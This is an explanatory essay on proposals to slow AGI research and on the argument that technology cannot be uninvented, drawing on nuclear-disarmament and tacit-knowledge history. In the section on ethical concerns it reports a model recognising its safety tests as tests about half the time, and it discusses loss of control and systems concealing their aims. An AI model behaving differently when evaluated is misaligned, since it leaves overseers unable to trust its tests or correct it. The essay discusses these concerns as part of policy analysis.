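# Should research on artificial general intelligence be slowed? The "cannot be uninvented" argument and its critics

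## What would slowing research on AGI mean, and why do people want it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. People can disagree about whether a particular system meets this definition, since it might outperform the average office worker but not a specialist. Several companies are trying to build AGI. Many people, including some employees of those companies, think on ethical grounds that the work should slow down or stop. A common reply is that nobody can uninvent a technology, so restraint is futile. Judging that reply requires knowing what would be slowed and why people want to slow it.

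In popular use, "strong AI" is another name for AGI, but philosophers mean something different by it. John Searle, who introduced the term in 1980, used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, not merely imitate one. The two senses differ because a machine could do all the work of a physicist without having any inner life. The philosophical sense hardly matters to most of the argument about slowing research, which concerns what AI systems can do, but it matters a good deal to one of the ethical concerns below.

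Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who would accept AGI want to ban superintelligence.

A slowdown would apply to capability research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more. Almost everyone in this debate wants to speed up safety research, which makes the systems more reliable and controllable. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a more useful worker. Developers can still try to write rules that separate them. The AI company Anthropic is testing one such rule, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For 14 days after a new leading model finishes training, the company will not use it for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but may use it for security and safety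 research.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes specialised chips, data and algorithms. The developer starts with a network whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, which are random at first. The first stage of training, pretraining, is the most expensive and time-consuming, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). The model predicts what comes next in huge quantities of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The result is a file containing the final weights. Anyone who has the file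 and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

A government or company that wanted to restrict AI development would have to restrict one or more of these parts, which are very different kinds of thing. Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, comes from physical chips in giant data centres. Algorithms are ideas, and better ones reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model in early 2025 which rivalled the best American ones and reportedly needed a fraction of the computing power. She takes this as a warning against treating compute as a measure of intelligence. Weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, which is why Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated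 clusters of machines.

### From a delayed release to a permanent ban

Nearly all proposals to slow down AI would restrict the next models and leave the present ones in use, though people often imagine that slowing down means switching off ChatGPT. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's models as before.

The mildest is delayed release: a developer finishes a model and keeps it from the public while testers look for dangers and engineers add safeguards. This limits who can use the model, but it need not slow research at all, because the developer can put the unreleased model to work in its own laboratory. That is no hypothetical. The models that are speeding up Anthropic's research are ones it has not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

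Pacing goes further, holding the speed of capability progress below what is technically possible without stopping it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". Mynavi News reported that by the end of November he had suggested that federal law require a developer that had trained a much more capable model to wait some 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. Another form of pacing would cap the compute that any company may use to train a single model, and raise the cap slowly.

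OpenAI answered Amodei within hours by proposing a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Unlike a waiting period, which slows progress from the day it takes effect, a cap on capability restrains nothing until systems come near it, and after that it might hold them back for years.

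A pause is a stop to some class of AI work, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In the conditional version, companies carry on until a model shows a dangerous capability that the rules name in advance, such as finding unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use. The developer must then prove that it can control the model before making it more powerful. The pause lasts until the developer has that proof, which could mean almost no delay or a delay of years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for such a trigger, and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and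 then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China.

A treaty ban would turn a pause into a joint prohibition, under which states agree that nobody will build systems beyond some level and check on one another. Lifland gives a practical reason for going international. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

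The most extreme option is relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology at all, with no planned end. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds something like this view about superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism*, written as thezvi, he attacks the idea that people should plan to let AI systems take charge, and concludes that the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Someone who holds this view could still want today's AI models used in every hospital.

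### The ethical concerns

Loss of control is the concern that developers raise most insistently. They train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then they test it. A system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, and this is very hard to correct if the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised its safety tests as tests around half the time, which makes its good behaviour in them weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. In the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

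People can misuse an AI system even if it never escapes human control, because it may obey the wrong person. Few people have the skill to mount a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a model that supplies that skill on request removes the protection this scarcity has provided. It is less clear how far this supports delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that the danger depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. A careful developer might be able to build and test good safeguards while still moving quickly.

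Some people also want a slowdown because they fear AGI would concentrate power. Rulers and owners have always needed the cooperation of many other people, who could refuse it. Whoever controlled AGI would need far fewer of them, since it could do the work of officials, engineers and analysts. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives this concern as a reason to spread the technology widely, so it can also be used to argue against a slowdown. A slowdown would itself concentrate power if it locked in today's leaders or let one agency decide who may train a model.

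The worry about work is more directly about speed. Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* distinguishes between replacing jobs and redesigning them so that the same employees can do much more. Replacement brings in revenue sooner, but the columnist expects it to end in "social carnage", while redesign preserves jobs but takes time and thought. If that is right, companies under pressure to earn back what they spent on training AI models will tend to choose replacement, and a slower pace would make redesign more likely.

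Another objection concerns consent. A few thousand people at a handful of companies are making decisions that put everyone at risk, and almost nobody outside those companies has agreed to this. Medical researchers may not test a drug on people who have not consented, even when they expect it to help, and one can ask why AGI developers should have more freedom. OpenAI conceded part of this in its 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, which said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems. The company admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The objection does not depend on the risk being large, but a similar objection applies to slowing research, since patients who might benefit from faster progress have not consented to a delay.

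The last concern is about the AI systems themselves. If strong AI in Searle's sense is possible, a developer that trains, copies and deletes models by the thousand might be doing so to beings with interests. No accepted test would show whether this is happening, and any mistake would be repeated with every copy. Searle thought that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind, and anyone who agrees can set this concern aside for systems that are only programs.

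People who want to "slow down AI" may want quite different things, because their concerns have different remedies. Delaying release helps a fair amount against misuse by outsiders, but very little against a loss of control that begins inside the developer's data centre. A slower pace addresses the worry about work. A public decision would do more than any particular speed to meet the objection about consent. Doubts about moral status, if taken seriously, might be a reason not to build certain systems at all.

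### AI systems in AI research

The question has become pressing in late 2026 because developers report that AI does a growing share of AI research. People who want a slowdown fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Each model would do more of the work on its successor, so the successor would arrive sooner and people would have less time to check it before it started on the next one.

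Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic put the share for February at under 1%, and disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, put in about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work, according to Rodriguez. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much faster the research goes. Some of the agents' work may have gone into experiments that no human would have bothered to run.

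The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

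Part of the evidence comes from a benchmark index that Anthropic maintains, on which its models' scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express also reported that employees using the most capable internal model guessed, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The gain for the company as a whole was twofold, so that guess looks either inflated or true only of work that was not a bottleneck for the research.

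Even this check rests on data that Anthropic supplied. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In the reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much". That seems fair, since the evidence supports a speedup reasonably well but not any particular estimate of its size.

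The size of the speed-up matters, though, because Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. Three months later, METR's central estimate of the overall speed-up was about twofold.

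### Wanting a slowdown and being able to have one

Amodei wants to slow down, and in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", two claims that need separate arguments. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The last two bear only on whether a pause is desirable. The first involves both questions, because he considers a pause a bad idea on the assumption that some countries would not join it, which is a claim about feasibility.

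Lifland more clearly separates whether a slowdown is desirable from whether it is possible. He thinks a long slowdown would be desirable but does not know whether China would agree to one, and he proposes seeking an agreement to find out. Someone could also think that a slowdown is possible but unwise, or wise but impossible.

The answer also depends on the proposal. A company can plainly manage a 14-day wait on its own, but that is very little evidence that the world could keep up a ban for fifty years. The claim that a technology cannot be uninvented concerns only whether a slowdown is possible. If it holds for every proposal from pacing upwards, there is little point in asking whether a slowdown would be good; otherwise, that question is still open.

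## What does the "cannot be uninvented" argument claim?

The claim that nobody can uninvent a technology is older than the dispute over AGI. It comes from the debate over nuclear disarmament, where opponents of abolishing nuclear weapons used it. It is hard to say who coined the phrase (some speakers prefer "disinvent"), but the reasoning behind it was in print by 1983.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

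That year the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, six scholars of whom four had served in American administrations, published *Living with Nuclear Weapons*. The group concluded that governments should control nuclear arms instead of trying to get rid of them, and that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope". In a review with the same title, Cleary (1984) objected to the group's assumption that nobody can abolish nuclear weapons because the knowledge to produce them exists. Cleary was a hostile reviewer writing for a peace-movement newspaper, but the quoted phrase is the group's own.

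Jonathan Schell, a writer at *The New Yorker*, started from the same fact about knowledge and reached the opposite conclusion. In his book *The Abolition* (1984), he called the nuclear peril "everlasting in its staying power", a phrase Solly Zuckerman quoted in his review for The New York Review of Books. Schell nevertheless thought that states could dismantle every weapon. McFarlane's (1984) review, also titled *The Abolition*, explains the reasoning. A state that takes the warheads off its missiles needs time to put them back before it can fight a nuclear war. If it dismantles the warheads, it needs longer, perhaps months or years, to rebuild them. Schell thought this also offered military planners some reassurance, because a disarmed state could rearm if a rival cheated, and that ability would deter the rival much as the weapons had.

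Zuckerman, who had been Britain's chief scientific adviser for defence, replied in a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books that the nuclear powers would not disarm, partly because no country could rearm in about a month, as Schell hoped they could. He may well have been right about how long rearming would take. But if rebuilding is slow, knowing how to make a weapon is very different from having one, and disarmament tries to keep countries from going beyond the knowledge. Schell's later essay *The Power of Abolition* accepted that the latent nuclear capacity of nations "can never be entirely erased", but still proposed a legal ban that would make possession a crime against humanity.

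The argument reached AI in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that Joy drew on the history of nuclear and biological arms control. Joy did not believe that any shield would protect people from the most dangerous future technologies, including AI, and wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment".

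The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought that giving up whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian government, deprive people of cures and wealth, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. But he accepted narrower bans, for example on machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

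### The three premises

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Knowledge, once gained, lasts.
2. What can be built will be built.
3. So one party's restraint changes nothing that matters.

The conclusion is that slowing or stopping AGI research is futile. People tend to treat the third premise as following from the other two, which is why it begins with "so", but it needs its own support.

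The best argument that knowledge lasts is that it can survive the loss of any particular document. AI research is spread across many thousands of papers, code repositories and researchers in many countries, and a government that wanted to erase it would have to reach all of them. Even if it succeeded, people would remember that the technology had worked. Researchers who know that a solution exists can look for it with much more confidence than the people who first found it.

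The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of the claim that what can be built will be built. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls it the technological completion conjecture. It states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

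The conjecture is often quoted in a looser form. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for instance, applies it to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, while Bostrom's own wording covers only important basic ones. The conjecture also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so people might get the capability by a route nobody has yet thought of.

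Bostrom argues that neglecting a technology does not prevent it forever. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, researchers may reach it indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Suppose training an AGI would cost $10 billion today and the cost halves every year as chips and algorithms improve. After ten years it would cost about $10 million, which many organisations could afford. A ban on AGI alone would not stop this, because the rest of science would continue and Bostrom's condition would still hold.

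He does not claim to have proved the conjecture. It would be false if some capability were too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or if people could have developed something important but never did, even though science continued. Supporters of relinquishment hope for the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture against them as an established fact is assuming the point in dispute.

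Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, rely heavily on simultaneous invention as evidence. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Barnett and his co-authors also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

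This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had aluminium. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone holds back, because nobody was trying to hold back aluminium or the telephone. Even the two-year gap before GPT-4 depended partly on particular people's decisions, as Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. He notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by wealthy donors who did not expect a return.

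Barnett and his co-authors also cite the Aztecs as evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached them in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. Drago answers that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. It seems to me more telling than the wheel that writing appeared in Mesopotamia some two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica, a gap known from general history.

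 If that is what convergence looks like, then "what can be built will be built" leaves room for very long delays.

Hindsight also makes technology look more inevitable than it was. Maas notes that people remember the dangerous weapons states built and mostly forget the ones that were planned but never built. Few people have heard, for example, of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

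The best argument for the remaining premise, that one party's restraint changes nothing, is based on competition. A developer that stops will lose customers and staff to developers that continue, and will lose any influence it had over how they behave. Carl Shulman, commenting on Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, goes further and argues that if the United States slowed down alone, the race would become tighter and leave less room for caution when caution matters. If he is right, one country's restraint makes the situation worse, so the premise that it changes nothing is false as stated.

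### Arguments that people confuse with it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society has to adapt to whatever comes. It is a theory about all of history, and the "cannot be uninvented" argument needs a much weaker claim. Bostrom, for example, does not accept any strong form of determinism. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. The history of refrigerators also gives reason for doubt. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. People were always likely to get refrigerators of some kind, but the kind depended on who had the power to decide.

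"If we don't, someone else will" is a claim about rivals, and the permanence of knowledge doesn't settle whether it is true. A rival may be able to use knowledge now that could later be lost, or no rival may want to use knowledge that is permanent. The claim also loses its force once every capable party agrees to stop and can check on the others. Permanent knowledge would still be a problem, because the parties would have to keep to the agreement for as long as anyone could break it.

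Perhaps the most common defence of building AGI is that it is "just too useful not to build", according to *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Guardian. This could be a prediction that people will not be able to resist building something so useful, or a recommendation that they should not resist. The recommendation does not follow from the prediction, because something can be hard to resist and still be bad to use, as heroin is.

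Kurzweil's reply to Joy conflates these. His point about lost cures is a recommendation and his point about irresponsible people working underground is a claim about rivals, but neither depends on whether a technology can be uninvented.

### The argument in its current forms

The most concrete version of the argument concerns open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Encryption software is a fair precedent. As Barnett and colleagues recount, the American government classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and promoted a chip with a back door for the authorities. The effort collapsed within five years, as encryption software spread over the internet. This version is sound for models whose weights are already public, but it does not apply to models that developers have not yet trained or have kept private.

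Effective accelerationists, a movement in Silicon Valley that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, make a far more sweeping claim. The Guardian piece quotes their manifesto: "The ratchet of progress only ever turns in one direction." They present AGI as a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics, the law that disorder in an isolated system never decreases overall. But that law doesn't determine which machines people will build, and a world that never builds AGI would still obey it.

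Mechanize's essay is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Barnett and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, the future course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were nearly as good, while nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite efforts to limit them. They accept that human cloning looks like a genuine exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their considered claim is therefore narrower than their opening one. They think that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

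Drago objects that this claim is unfalsifiable, because whenever people did not build a technology, Mechanize can say its advantages must not have been decisive. The objection is fair unless someone says in advance which technologies count as decisive. One could test the claim by listing the technologies that military planners expected to be decisive and checking how many their governments built.

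Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think full automation is inevitable, but that people should hasten it so that medical cures and material abundance come sooner. They also concede that delay may be possible. But if getting those cures a few years earlier is worth working for, then a few years matter, and a delay of a few years might matter for safety too.

Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he thinks it is infeasible because authoritarian states would carry on, whereas the "cannot be uninvented" argument relies on knowledge outlasting a ban. Immediately afterwards, he writes that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who thought all restraint futile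 could not consistently hold these views. Amodei thinks a slower pace is achievable but a full stop is not, and whether he is right depends mostly on what rivals would do.

### What follows if AGI will come eventually

Schell was writing about bombs that already existed. Some present AI model may meet a loose definition of AGI, but nobody has built the more capable systems that a pause or a treaty would cover, so holding them back would mean declining to build them rather than uninventing them.

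A defender can answer that much of the method for building AGI is already public, and that today's models need only more chips and refinement to become AGI. If so, the last steps may be hard to block. But the permanence of knowledge does not imply that so little work remains. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission early in 1939 and could not take it back, but the United States still needed a vast industrial programme to have a bomb by 1945.

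Even if AGI is certain to come one day, it is still open when it will come, who will build it and how safe it will be. Suppose an AI system that can run a research laboratory without human help arrives in either 2028 or 2048. Both dates are consistent with Bostrom's conjecture, which doesn't specify one. Suppose also that, in either case, safety researchers find a reliable way in 2036 to tell whether such a system is concealing its aims. If the system arrives in 2028, people will run such systems for eight years without being able to check them. If it arrives in 2048, researchers will have had the test for twelve years before anyone switches the first system on, and will probably have learned where the test fails.

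The date could also affect who builds AGI. In 2028 it would probably be one of today's leading companies, working in a hurry. In 2048 it might be an international laboratory operating under a treaty, or a dictatorship that had violated one.

None of this makes 2048 the better date. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die in the twenty years between, and some of them might have lived if AGI had sped up medicine from 2028. That is a serious objection to delay, but someone who thinks delay is impossible cannot use it, because those deaths count against a slowdown only if the slowdown would delay AGI.

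Bostrom accepts that funding one line of research over another could bring some capabilities sooner. He also thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and culture around them, and people's choices. Obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

The argument has much more force against an indefinite ban than a temporary one. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year. It would have about a 67% chance of lasting 20 years (0.98^20), but only about a 13% chance of lasting a century. The 2% is made up, and the real figure might well rise as chips became cheaper. But any constant yearly risk of failure will almost certainly end the ban eventually. Supporters of relinquishment therefore have to explain how that risk could keep falling towards zero, unlike someone who wants ten more years for safety research.

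### What the argument does establish

Existing models and published methods will persist. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or papers that researchers around the world have read. Any slowdown would therefore have to start from roughly the present level of capability. It could do little about the harm people can already do with public models, which would require other defences, such as fixing the security flaws those models can find.

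Knowledge of a technology can survive without the technology staying in use, though. Antinuclear activists wrote in Common Dreams after the release of the film *Oppenheimer* that saying a technology will always be with us because nobody can disinvent it "is like saying you will always be alive because you can’t be disborn". People keep a technology going only while they want it. The Stanley Motor Carriage Company sold more than ten thousand steam cars between 1897 and 1927, and anyone could build one today, but hardly anyone does.

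The comparison applies less well to AGI. Drivers gave up steam cars because something better came along, and the activists expect nuclear weapons to be abandoned too because they consider them useless as well as dangerous. Few people expect AGI to be useless, so if people abandon it, or never build it, they will have to do so while it still looks tempting.

Even if published methods survive, they are of little use without people who can apply them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the designers' unwritten skills, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented.

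## Can the knowledge behind a technology be lost?

Whether knowledge can be lost depends on what kind it is. Explicit knowledge can be put into words, equations, diagrams or computer files. Once thousands of libraries and hard drives hold copies, only a social catastrophe would destroy them all. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down and mostly pass on by working side by side. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since nobody learns it from a manual. If everyone who has a tacit skill stops practising it and trains nobody else, the skill is lost when they die.

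The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this distinction to the bomb. They accepted that the physics and much of the engineering are permanently in the public domain. But they argued that if states stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, nearly everyone who had done the work would be dead. A government that wanted a bomb would have textbooks, diagrams and perhaps some old components, but it would still have to rediscover much of what the designers had known. By uninvention, they meant that building a bomb would then be more like inventing it again than copying it. They did not discuss whether so long a gap is likely or desirable.

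### What it took to build the bomb, and to build it again

MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines*. Much of the article's evidence concerns how badly physicists underestimated the work of building an atomic bomb. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

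Lectures in April 1943 already gave new recruits the basic idea of the bomb, but building it was much harder. The laboratory had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, which would have started the chain reaction early and wasted most of the explosion. They had to switch to implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes the plutonium from all sides at once. Nobody had needed such precise explosives before, and the staff had to learn to mould them without cracks or bubbles. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, because the early work on plutonium required skill with tiny samples.

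Later programmes had a working bomb to imitate, and at least two of them tried to copy it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a diagram and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Although Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority, it still took four years. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people to staff the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and recalled that his team had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments.

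Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped compile a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, and the programme took five years.

By MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates, the United States took three years from the start of work to its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France five, China nine and India ten. The United States was the fastest even though it was the only one with nothing to copy. But these figures are weak evidence about skill, because producing plutonium or enriched uranium is slow and expensive whatever the designers know, the Soviet Union was recovering from a ruinous war, and Britain had far less money than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that each of the later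 countries seems to have succeeded at its first test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders can barely learn the craft.

The United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Livermore had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two bombs fizzled, and one was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Because Livermore was deliberately trying an unfamiliar core material, uranium hydride, these failures may show only that new designs fail more often, rather than that documents are not enough to build a working bomb.

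Interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories give more direct evidence. By the 1980s designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy of the real explosion was within 25% of it. They used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust, or whether a scratch on a component mattered. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer tried and failed to put all this into a classified textbook. By one estimate, the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

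MacKenzie and Spinardi advise some caution about this testimony. Some of it came from opponents of a nuclear test ban, who had an interest in saying that nothing could replace testing. The designers were also working on compact, highly tuned warheads, whereas a larger and simpler bomb leaves more room for error.

### Slower, but probably not impossible

Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that a lack of tacit knowledge is likely to slow a weapons programme and raise its cost, but not to stop it. He cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. This seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb, which they did.

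Dennis also points out that anyone who sets out to build a bomb now knows it can work, which the first builders did not. The Soviet team, for example, felt able to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept the point, and it is one reason they call their own claim qualified. Another is that nuclear power stations and conventional arms factories would preserve related skills during any period of disarmament. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, they also acknowledge that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

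Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has thought to write it down. Iran had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet many of its early ones destroyed themselves. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, explains that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin unbalanced the machines, which spin at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The engineers found the cause themselves, after losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. The explanation has now appeared in a physics magazine, so others can avoid the same mistake.

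Even skills that are hard to describe spread through training. Carrigan found that almost every successful nuclear state sent some of its first scientists to foreign laboratories, often under the label of civil nuclear energy, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Such tacit knowledge spreads more slowly than a blueprint, and a government that wants to contain it has to monitor who trains whom.

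Other skills are eventually built into machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer this kind of objection with the case of Iraq, which was good at buying nuclear equipment before the 1991 Gulf War but still needed time to learn how to run it. The war cut the programme short, so nobody knows how much time it would have needed. Iraq might well have been slower still if it had had to make the equipment itself.

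Simulation and record-keeping might preserve the designers' skill too. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and Gusterson (2005) describes a "virtual" period in the laboratories' history, whose puzzles include how to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s and how to convert old simulation programs for much more powerful computers. This work makes some of the old skill explicit. When weapons were still being tested, designers would not use a new program until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Designers can still check a program against those results, but the check doesn't show how well the program will handle a design unlike any tested before. They need judgement for that, and fewer and fewer of them have seen a test contradict a prediction.

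Production skill can disappear even while the weapons stay in service. In the 1980s, American plants made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead carried on the navy's Trident missiles. When the warheads needed refurbishing, the responsible agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. According to a Government Accountability Office report quoted in Fox News' *nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. Experts had to go back through the old records, and the refurbishment fell more than a year behind, partly for this reason. A rich state with a working weapons complex had accidentally forgotten, in about two decades, how to make a part it needed, but this delayed the refurbishment without depriving it of the warhead.

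Counting the surviving experts may not be a good way to measure such losses. The sociologist Benjamin Sims sees tacit knowledge as something that people produce in their working relationships, rather than a stock that each expert holds. The interviews with designers partly support his view, since no design went into production without intensive review by other designers, and MacKenzie and Spinardi describe judgement as communal as well as individual. If Sims is right, an organisation could lose a skill while all its experts were alive, just by splitting them up. A new team with real work to do could also develop its own judgement without veterans to teach it. MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that this is what they mean by reinvention, but the possibility still makes a gap of two generations look less decisive.

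Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of a technology as a matter of degree. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps the staff, factories and institutions it would need to start again. In strong decline, it has lost so much of these that rebuilding them is very hard. The American nuclear weapons complex was in weak decline in the 1990s, as senior officials lost interest and experts left, and the government had to act to stop it from getting worse. Ritchie does not think anything can guarantee permanent disarmament, because a state that made nuclear weapons a national priority, whatever the time and cost, could probably build them again.

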